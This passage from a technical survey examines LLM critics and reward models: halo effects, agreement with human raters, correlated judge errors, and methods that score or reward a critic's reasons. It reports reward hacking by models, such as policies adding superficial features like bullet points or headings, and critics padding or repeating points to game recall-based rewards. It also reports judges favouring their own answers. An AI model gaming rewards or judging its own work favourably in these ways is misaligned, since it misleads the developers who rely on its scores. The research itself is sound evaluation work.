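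Critics also score chatbot answers harshly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language models with human raters on seven graded collections, most of them dialogues or answers to questions. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower scores than people did on average. Other researchers, however, found that critics were lenient when they had no reference answer, so a developer can't assume that a critic will be harsh or lenient.

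### Halo

The halo effect occurs when a critic's overall impression of an answer affects ratings that should be separate. Suppose a critic gives answer B about the Eiffel Tower a 4 for correctness instead of a 2, despite the wrong date, because the answer is well written. With the earlier weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the answer's total rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and it beats answer A's 3.7. Unlike a constant offset, this error doesn't cancel, because it affects only one of the two answers.

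Halo is difficult to measure because a good essay is often good in several ways, so its scores should be similar even without halo. Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion, then measured halo as the average correlation between this model's errors on different criteria. On the Brazilian essays, halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

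When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as trained human raters, the judges showed less halo than the people. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite. The human raters averaged about 0.15 on two sets of English essays, but the judges in that comparison had scored different essays on different criteria.

| Essays | Judges, median halo | Two human raters |
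|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In both sets, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human. The human figures are much higher than before because Sunkavalli fitted the model to people and judges together. A measure that changes this much with the method can't be used to compare studies. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and acknowledges that a result in the expected direction had come in before anyone asked for the second test.

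Human ratings of chatbot answers may also show a halo effect. In the HelpSteer2 sample used by *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness. Wrong answers are usually unhelpful, which explains some of the correlation, but the two ratings are close to being the same measurement. A critic that judged correctness on its own might therefore agree with these labels less than one that reused its helpfulness score for correctness.

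### One dimension at a time or all together?

Scoring each dimension in a separate call seems to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 Brazilian essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge did not improve.

Whether separate calls improve agreement with people is much less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three language models on nine collections, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole list in one call. Only four of the 27 differences in accuracy were clear. On essays by English learners, two judges were about 6 points more accurate with the whole list. With separate calls, one judge was 5.3 points more accurate on long answers to questions, and another was 4.5 points more accurate on HelpSteer2. Only the two essay results remained significant after the paper's main correction for the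 number of comparisons.

Separate calls seem to lower judges' agreement with people more when the judges must give written reasons. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Separate calls lowered average agreement by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts. When they had to give a reason before each verdict, the drop was 3.0 points, and agreement fell for every judge. The reasons were about twice as long in separate calls, but the study doesn't establish whether length caused the larger drop.

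Separate calls have some value for a developer who needs independent dimension scores, for example to adjust their weights, but may not help one who only wants to predict human verdicts. They also cost more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges.

### Which dimensions critics and people agree on

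In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected 5,364 answers by nine language models. Three people rated every answer on six dimensions, and the nine models then rated the answers too. The table shows how well the people agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much like kappa but works with more than two raters.

| Dimension | All three people agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
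|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 83% | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 |

The judges' rank correlations with people were highest on completeness and helpfulness, where they exceeded 0.4. Alpha was also highest on these dimensions, but raw agreement was not. People gave most answers nearly the same score for conciseness, so there were few differences for a critic to detect, and a low correlation is weak evidence of the critic's ability. A better test would include more answers with obvious padding. The judges date from 2024, and newer models may have higher correlations, but the small differences in human scores would limit them too.

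Mikhailov and colleagues' results match the three dimensions of a critique more closely. Relevance, which they define as completing the user's request, is close to instruction following, and naturalness is part of style. They measure agreement with the F1 score, averaged over three possible verdicts (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie). The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.5 on relevance, 53.2 on truthfulness and 40.2 on naturalness. All 12 judges agreed with people more on relevance than on naturalness.

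Some of the disagreement about naturalness may come from the human annotators. They declared a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. The answers differed between languages, but such a large gap suggests that the annotators had different ideas of what counts as a tie. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so there is no way to tell how often two would have agreed.

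A critic's agreement with people can also depend on who wrote the answer. To separate favouritism from severity, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression which, leaving out some terms, is

critic's score = δ + β × human score + γ (only if the critic wrote the answer)

δ is the critic's severity, β measures how closely it follows human scores, and γ is the bonus it gives its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave their own answers a bonus, which was especially large for correctness. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers a penalty, mostly on faithfulness. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the overall bonus was comparable to a gap of 0.02, which is small but enough to change the order of two models with similar scores.

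Any bonus a policy gives its own answers roughly cancels when it criticises two of them, because both get it. But when one of the answers comes from another model, only the policy's own answer gets the bonus, which becomes part of the training signal.

### Nine judges, two votes

Critics can agree with one another and still be wrong. In Mikhailov and colleagues' experiment, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with people. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, usually because the annotator judged the comparison a tie.

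Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of judges really provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. A judge made an error when it disagreed with the majority. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of effective votes among k judges is

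k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If the judges' errors were independent, φ would be 0 and the nine judges would count as nine independent votes. The measured φ was 0.391, so they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Their average is about as noisy as the average of two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the count above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

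Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. That objection applies less to RewardBench, where the labels are fixed. The nine judges had only 1.99 effective votes there, and their majority verdict was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. But identifying the best judge requires labelled data, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has none. These were all classification or preference tasks, and the result may differ for scores on separate dimensions.

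### How to test a critic's ratings

A test that avoids these problems could work as follows:

1. Have people rate each dimension separately, using the same definitions as the critic. If possible, use different people for each dimension, so that someone who enjoyed the prose doesn't also rate correctness. Raters should check correctness against evidence.
2. Use at least three raters per answer and keep their individual ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a collection with this kind of design, in which experts and crowd workers rated 1,600 summaries on four dimensions. Agreement between people gives the critic a realistic target. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a judge passes if its kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80.
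3. Set aside a fixed group of anchor answers that cover the whole scale. Include fluent answers with false statements and clumsy answers that are true, because random samples contain few such conflicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, people preferred different answers on different specific criteria in only about 10% of pairs. To test for halo directly, change 1899 to 1889 in answer B and check that only the correctness score moves.
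4. For each dimension, report the correlation, the average difference from human scores and an interval for both. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) reports agreement separately for each measure and treats those on which people disagreed most as secondary.
5. Break the results down by type of task. Most judges in *Play Favorites* favoured their own answers more on open questions than on summaries, and the judges in Sunkavalli's audit changed in severity between the Brazilian and English essays. If each task type needs an interval of about ±0.1 around a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 200 answers of its own.
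6. Score the anchor answers again after any change to the critic or its prompt. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the English instructions was enough to change which judges were strictest. Twenty anchor essays usually revealed four of the five version changes, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. Until the developer has corrected for any shift, old and new scores shouldn't go into the same training set.

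## Do critics give the reasons that people give?

Critics give only some of the reasons that people give, even when they reach the same verdict. In a 2026 test of 19 language models, the best gave about 40% of the reasons that human annotators had written.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Label accuracy can't measure whether critics give the reasons that people give, because a critic that guesses between two answers will be right about half the time. Suppose a critic picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and guesses only when it can't tell what makes one answer better. Its 20 mistakes are all wrong guesses, so it probably also made about 20 correct guesses. About a quarter of its 80 correct verdicts are therefore lucky, but they still count towards its accuracy.

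Spurious correctness is a right verdict with wrong or trivial reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* includes an example of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A human faulted one for historical inaccuracies. The critic rejected the same answer, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the other had a better structure. If the inaccurate answer had been the better organised one, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong verdict.

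Papers also call this problem "outcome-process inconsistency" or "deceptive alignment". The second term usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue different aims later. A critic can be right for the wrong reasons without having such aims.

This problem is much less common in mathematics. When the same researchers checked models' solutions to 500 problems against reference solutions, they found very few right answers with invalid reasoning. A model that reasons wrongly will still choose correctly between two answers about half the time, but it will rarely arrive at the right number.

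Comparing a critic's reasons with people's tests only what the critic writes, not whether those reasons influenced its verdict.

### Marking critiques against GPT-4's

An early attempt to score critiques used a language model as the standard. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed a method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 answers the question itself and writes its own critique of the answer under review, which serves as the reference critique. It then splits both critiques into single claims and checks them one at a time:

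- Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique states or implies.
- F1, which combines the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In one case, the question says that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and asks which one. The model under review wrongly answered "Kevin". The critic, Vicuna-33B, called the answer correct and asked only for a clearer explanation. Five of the critic's seven claims were true, so its precision was 0.71. It covered two of the five claims in GPT-4's critique, so its recall was 0.40. These give an F1 of 20/39, or 0.51, although the paper prints 10/39.

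This critique approves a wrong answer, which would mislead a reward model, yet it gets about half marks. Every claim has the same weight, so approving the wrong answer lowers the score no more than a mistaken remark about wording does.

Human-written critiques do surprisingly badly on this measure. They had the highest precision of the five sources that Sun and colleagues compared, at 83.2%, but their F1 was only 64.0%, below GPT-3.5 (68.7%) and AUTO-J, a 13-billion-parameter critic (71.1%). The human critiques in the test set made 3.3 claims on average, compared with 7.0 for GPT-4's, and a critique that names only the one fault that matters will have low recall.

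Sun and colleagues checked their method against human markers. MetaCritique's F1 scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with scores calculated from the markers' decisions, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for ratings that GPT-4 gave directly. But the markers used the same GPT-4 reference answers and critiques, so the result shows that GPT-4 can check claims about as well as people can, but doesn't show that its critique is the right standard. Human raters gave the reference critiques an average of 6.6 out of 7, so these were probably good critiques, though not the only good ones. The researchers acknowledge that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where critics can make many different valid points.

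Ye and colleagues used MetaCritique to score all six of their critics except GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows these scores alongside the change in average RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, when reward models receive each critic's critiques.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Change, LLaMA-2 7B base | Change, Command 35B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.548 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
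| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.623 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
| Command R | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.625 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Command R+ | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.642 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.644 | +4.2 | +1.1 |

LLaMA-2 7B Chat had the lowest F1 and was also the least useful critic. F1 is little help in ranking the other four, whose scores are within about 0.02 of each other. Mixtral had the highest F1, but on Command 35B its critiques helped less than those of three critics with lower scores. Command R+ had the highest precision and produced the largest gain on both base models. Perhaps true claims help a reward model more than complete coverage does, but five critics are too few to tell.

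These scores measure agreement with GPT-4, so they also can't show whether a critic thinks like a person. The human critics ranked fourth out of five on this measure.

### What human annotators wrote

A direct comparison needs a large collection of reasons written by people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one made at Nvidia, which contains 40,476 pairs of answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Three to five people judged each pair independently and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific prompts and experience as software engineers for the coding ones. They could search the internet but not use language models.

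The guidelines required annotators to prioritize overall helpfulness, then instruction following and factual accuracy, then clarity, and to consider length only when everything else was equal. Annotators also had to weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that gets the date and city right but names England.

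### Counting the human reasons a critic finds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used these explanations to measure what they call rationale consistency. They took 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's four subject areas and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate points, merge repeated points and drop vague ones such as "Response 1 is better". They kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4. They checked 93 of the resulting lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

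The critic under test lists its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Every critic gives the same number of reasons, for example five. Another language model then compares the critic's reasons with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it identifies the same fault with the same key evidence, and 0 if it contradicts the human point or is too vague to locate the fault.

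Let sᵢⱼ be the score for matching human point i with the critic's reason j. For pair k, the total is

Sₖ = max Σ sᵢⱼ

where the sum covers the matched points and reasons, and the maximum is over all ways of matching them that use each point and each reason at most once. If pair k has nₖ human points and there are N pairs, then

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ

This is a form of recall because it measures how many of the human reasons the critic finds. Researchers call it "soft" because partial matches count. The one-to-one rule prevents a critic from getting credit for several points with one broad complaint, such as "Response A ignores the instructions".

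In one example of a partial match, annotators had three objections to a story based on the *Naruto* comics. One was that the story confusingly gave a dragon the same name as an existing character. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the dragon but not the confusion, and got 0.25 for that objection. It missed the other two, so its score for the pair was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 chose the same answer and raised all three objections.

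The paper's main example is a request for advertisements for a game called Tips. The prompt asks for the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini agreed with the annotators that response B was better. The table shows which of the annotators' reasons the models gave.

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Yes | No |
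| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |

o3 scores 75% and o3-mini scores 0%, although their label accuracy on this pair is identical. o3-mini gave B credit for having "Under 100 Characters" in a heading, but didn't check the length of the advertisements. It also praised B's emoji and clearly labelled options. The annotators mostly judged instruction following, while o3-mini mostly judged style. A policy trained with such a critic could get a higher reward just by adding the heading.

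### Results for 19 models

When Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, those with higher label accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency. But some models with similar accuracy had very different rationale consistency. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's. Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-4.1 well below GPT-5. Someone choosing a critic by label accuracy alone could easily pick the cheaper model in each pair without noticing its lower rationale consistency.

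The best scores were only about 0.4, equivalent to fully matching fewer than two of the average 4.4 human points per pair. Most of the models came out in 2025, so current ones may do better.

The scores don't seem to depend much on which model does the matching. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-235B with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the scores typically differed by 0.006. This makes sense because deciding whether two sentences describe the same fault is easier than finding the fault. But both models used the same instructions, so they could make some of the same mistakes.

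The ranking of models also changed little with different annotators and material. On 207 pairs of creative texts annotated by a separate group, the rank correlation with the HelpSteer3 results was 0.85, though the order changed somewhat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place. These checks show that the measurement is repeatable, but not that the human points are the right ones or that the list is complete.

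### How often do right verdicts come with flawed critiques?

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* estimates how common spurious correctness is. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared models' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with the human critiques, and a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one. The table shows each model's label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the share of its right verdicts that came with flawed critiques.

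As a rough benchmark, the last column shows the share of right verdicts that would be lucky guesses if every wrong verdict were an unlucky guess, as in the example of the critic with 80% accuracy.

| Model | Label accuracy | Right verdicts with flawed critiques | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | 54% |

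Gemini and Claude differ by less than 2 points in label accuracy but by 7.5 points in their rates of flawed critiques. Some of that gap could be bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own critiques. The paper summarises the problem as affecting 20–30% of correct verdicts, although two of these three figures are higher.

Both large models have more flawed critiques than guessing would explain. Some of their right verdicts may rely on features that often accompany quality, such as detail. Others may rest on good reasons that the annotators didn't mention, since this method counts a critique as flawed if it differs too much from the human one. RM-R1 has fewer flawed critiques than expected, so some of its wrong verdicts were probably misjudgements instead of unlucky guesses.

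When a critic's verdict was wrong, its critique was almost never good. This is unsurprising, since a critic that finds the same main faults as the annotators will usually prefer the same answer.

To check their method, the researchers themselves labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. They then tried two ways of predicting these labels. In one, a language model judged the critique directly, using only the prompt and the answers. In the other, the model compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique, ignoring minor complaints. The table shows how often each method's predictions matched the researchers' labels.

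| Model | Judging directly | Comparing with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

All three models judged critiques much better by comparing them with the human critique than by judging them directly. This is most likely because the human critique gives the model information it lacks, just as a reference answer helps a critic that doesn't know the right answer. GPT-4o mini did far worse than chance when judging directly, which could happen if it approved nearly every critique and most were bad. At least with these models, a critic's own opinion of another critique is therefore a poor substitute for human reasons.

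The sample of 49 cases is small, and the 95% interval around Gemini's 92% runs from about 81% to 97%. The 92% may also be too high if the researchers had the human critiques in mind when they labelled the cases. But an 8% error rate in Gemini's marking wouldn't explain the main result. If Gemini were wrong about 8% of good critiques and 8% of flawed ones, the true rate of flawed critiques would be about 21% instead of 26% for Gemini, and about 43% instead of 44% for RM-R1.

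### How good a standard are the human reasons?

A critic can give a valid reason that is missing from the human list. One HelpSteer3 user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Response A answers as if the user meant Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5's critique was that this overlooks Douglas Hurd, who was also one of Thatcher's ministers. An annotator had also noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that split the comments discarded this remark as extraneous, so GPT-5's objection matched nothing on the human list.

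This didn't lower GPT-5's score, because its other reasons matched all three human points. Rationale consistency doesn't directly penalise extra reasons, though each one takes up a place on a fixed-length list. F1 does penalise them. A critic that finds a real bug the annotators overlooked would therefore gain nothing under rationale consistency and could lose points under F1. That is a serious limitation for correctness, because people miss many errors. In OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, for example, contractors usually preferred the model's critiques of code to those written by people.

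The reasons people give can also depend on how they interpret the prompt. The annotators took "count limit 100" to mean 100 characters for each advertisement. Three of response A's four advertisements exceed that limit, but only if the hashtags are included. If the user meant 100 words, response A is well within the limit, and the critic was right not to mention a length violation.

Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep only faults when it split the HelpSteer3 comments, so praise does not count as a reason. A remark that answer B about the Eiffel Tower is vivid, for example, would be dropped. This probably makes the test less sensitive to style, where people often prefer an answer for its merits. The test also excludes every pair with fewer than three points. If all the annotators had written only that answer B gives the wrong year, the pair would be left out, even though it is an ideal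 test of whether a critic has found the decisive reason.

The remaining points have equal weight. Suppose the annotators listed four faults: the wrong year in answer B, the excess length of answer A, its flat prose and the unnecessary names. A critic that missed only the wrong year would score 75%, the same as one that missed only the flat prose. HelpSteer3's guidelines instructed annotators not to judge answers by counting faults in this way.

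Some mismatches may arise because the critic doesn't know what the annotators were told. For code, the guidelines asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program worked. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a reward model trained only on these coding pairs was right about just 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, where only correctness matters. The researchers suggest the difference in criteria as a possible cause. A critic that judged code only by whether it ran would miss many of the annotators' reasons. By contrast, the prompt Wang and colleagues publish for their own reward model allows it to consider "any criteria you find appropriate".

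The largest uncertainty is how often people agree with one another's reasons. HelpSteer3's annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.89, but this measures agreement only on which answer they preferred and how strongly. It was also calculated after the researchers had kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded any pair where even those were more than 2 points apart on the preference scale. A comparable figure for the written reasons is hard to find.

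Annotators' reasons seem to vary a good deal. In the case of the supposed hypnosis, two annotators objected that response A suggested, without any evidence, that Howe had called himself "mesmerized". One of them also found its discussion of metaphors irrelevant. The third complained that response A didn't say that the user had got the name wrong. GPT-5 dropped another comment, which praised response A for identifying the right person, because it conflicted with this complaint. For the creative texts, Wang and colleagues removed all the pairs on which annotators disagreed, which left 207 of 350.

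This matters because the human list combines the reasons of three people. Suppose there are six good reasons to prefer an answer, and each annotator mentions two of them at random. Three annotators would together mention about 4.2 different reasons, close to the average in the test. A fourth annotator who also mentions two would match only a third of that list and score 0.33. By that comparison, a model that scores 0.4 would look as good as a person.

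But a critic that lists five reasons has a much easier task. If it listed five of the same six, it would score 0.83 on average. A score of 0.4 would then mean that about half of its reasons were not among the six. We can't tell whether 0.4 reflects poor judgement or ordinary differences of opinion without knowing how people would score if they gave the same number of reasons.

Researchers could find out by asking each annotator for five reasons and scoring those reasons against the other annotators' combined list. Specialists could also mark each of the critic's unmatched reasons as valid, trivial or false. GPT-5's remark about Douglas Hurd would count as valid, but o3-mini's praise for the heading "Under 100 Characters" would not.

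## Do wrong reasons harm training, and can human critiques correct them?

Wrong reasons probably harm training. In the available experiments, training with critics that gave worse reasons tended to produce worse policies, and rewarding critics for their reasons as well as their verdicts usually helped. Human critiques can provide the standard for good reasons, but critics trained on them still match the annotators' reasons only loosely.

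### Two critics with the same accuracy

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models that pick the better answer about equally often. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose language model. RRM-32B, which is more than twice as large, was trained specifically to judge answers. The two differ much more in spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts that come with wrong or trivial reasons. The table gives percentages.

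| Test | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The researchers then used each critic to train a policy, starting from Qwen3-8B. The critic compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer by another model. An answer earned 1 if it won and was not much longer than the fixed one, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily under both critics. But on tests of science, code, instruction following and general requests, only the policy trained with the Qwen3-14B critic improved, while the other policy's average score collapsed.

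An example from the paper suggests how this could happen. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and has bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A critic that picks the first answer for its bullet points gets the verdict right, because the sympathetic answer is also the one with bullet points. But during training, a policy can add bullet points to a cold answer, and the critic will still reward it.

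The comparison shows that critics with the same label accuracy can have very different effects on a policy. It doesn't show that wrong reasons caused the collapse, because the critics also differ in size, training and starting model. RRM-32B may simply judge badly on answers unlike those in the tests. The comparison also shows only one training run per critic, and reinforcement learning sometimes fails by chance.

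### The pattern across seven critics

Lai and colleagues also trained policies with five other critics. They compared each policy's average score with its critic's label accuracy and with the share of all pairs on which the critic got both the verdict and the reasons right. The table shows the correlations. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, leave out RRM-32B.

| Test | Label accuracy, all critics | Verdict and reasons, all critics | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B |
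|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Across all seven critics, label accuracy seems almost useless as a guide to training, largely because one policy collapsed. Among the other six, it predicts policy scores fairly well, though the combined measure does better on every test. Six critics are too few to be sure of the difference. On HelpSteer3, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.98 for label accuracy and from 0.33 to 0.99 for the combined measure. The six are also closely related, since they consist of two Qwen3 models and two trained versions of each.

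### A standard written and applied by Gemini 3 Pro

All these figures depend on reference reasons written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged three annotators' comments into one explanation. The other two datasets have no comments, so the researchers gave Gemini the preference label and prompted it to explain why that answer was favoured. Gemini then judged whether each critic's reasons matched these explanations.

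Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the critics under test, and it had the lowest spurious correctness: 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and less than 2% on the other two datasets. It has an obvious advantage because the standard is its own account of what matters. But other strong models also did well. When they reasoned first, GPT-5 had a rate of 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 12.5%, so the explanations probably reflect more than Gemini's own preferences. On PPE-Preference, however, Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts matched only 62.7% of the labels. For the other 37.3% of pairs, it had written a justification for a choice it didn't make when it judged the pair itself.

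Lai and colleagues had people check 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had picked the right answer. Measured against their decisions, Gemini's decisions about whether the critiques' reasons matched the reference reasons had an F1 score of 0.904. If about 60% of the critiques matched, as Gemini's own marks for Qwen3-14B imply, a judge that passed every critique would score 0.75 for matches. The check supports Gemini's matching but doesn't test whether the reference reasons are right, because the people compared the critiques with the same references.

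The measured rate of spurious correctness depends heavily on how critiques are marked. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, it was 12.4% in R-Align but 26.1% in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which compared the model's critiques directly with the human ones. R-Align also passed any critique that identified the decisive factors in the reference, whereas in the other study extra core arguments could lower a critique's score enough to fail it. Neither figure can be taken as the true rate, so the comparison between critics marked the same way deserves more weight than any single percentage.

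### Four ways to reward reasons

Researchers have tried four similar methods of correcting the problem, all of which train the critic with reinforcement learning.

**R-Align** gives the critic 1 point if its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. It uses the open model GPT-OSS-120B to compare the reasons because Gemini 3 Pro would be too expensive to use during training.

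**The rationale-consistency reward**, from Wang and colleagues, builds on their measure of how many human reasons a critic also gives. It multiplies the verdict score (1 or 0) by the average precision of the reasons:

AP = (1/n) Σ P(k)

Here n is the number of human reasons, and the sum covers each position k in the critic's list where the reason matches a human one. P(k) is the share of the critic's first k reasons that match. Suppose annotators gave four reasons for preferring one Eiffel Tower answer, and a critic's first and third reasons match two of them. Average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. With both matching reasons first, it would be 0.5. A critic therefore scores higher by starting with the reasons that people gave, but poor reasons added after the last match don't lower its score.

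RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives 1 point for a right verdict and a bonus, λ, if the critic's core arguments are close enough to the human ones. An early version based the bonus on recall, which the critic soon learned to exploit by listing far too many points. With F1 instead, the critic eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers had the marking model check for repetition first.

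Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the reward from the prompt, the answers and the critique. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, perhaps because similar critiques then earned different rewards. The predictor also had to keep learning during training, because its accuracy declined as the critic's writing changed.

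**EnGRICH**, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, uses a learned checklist instead. One model reads the prompt and the two answers and lists up to five key points that a good critique should make. Another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the score is

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a critique matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong, for example by stating that the date in answer B is correct. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If it had left the date out instead, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so an omission lowers the score less than a mistake does. But the score covers only points on the checklist, so a critic could invent a fault that the checklist doesn't mention without lowering the score.

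EnGRICH adds half of this score to the 1 point for a correct verdict, so the critique in the example gets 1.33 points. The table compares the four methods with ordinary training on verdicts.

| Method | Right verdict, good reasons | Right verdict, bad reasons | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R-Align | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rationale consistency | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RM-NLHF | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 |
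| EnGRICH | Up to 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

R-Align and the rationale-consistency reward treat a lucky guess as a failure. When a critic reaches the right verdict for a good reason missing from the reference, they also penalize it more than RM-NLHF and EnGRICH do, which withhold only the bonus.

### Why a wrong verdict earns no credit for its reasons

None of the methods rewards good reasons that end in a wrong verdict. This rarely discards anything useful, because wrong verdicts almost never come with good critiques. It also keeps the reasons connected to the verdict, since a critic rewarded for reasons alone could list every plausible fault in both answers and then choose between them at random.

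When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the critic similarly began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. In RM-NLHF, giving credit for reasons even when the verdict was wrong lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 63.4% to 62.8%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Similarity to the human critiques also stopped improving late in training and sometimes fell.

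The rule fails to reward accurate critiques when labels are wrong. If a hurried annotator preferred the Eiffel Tower answer with the false date, a critic that flagged the date and chose the other answer would receive no reward.

### Do the critics become more accurate?

In the researchers' own experiments, rewarding reasons always raised average label accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. The table shows percentages averaged over each study's tests.

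| Method | Starting model | Tests | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | 3 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Rationale consistency | Qwen3-14B | 2 | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Rationale consistency | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | 7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
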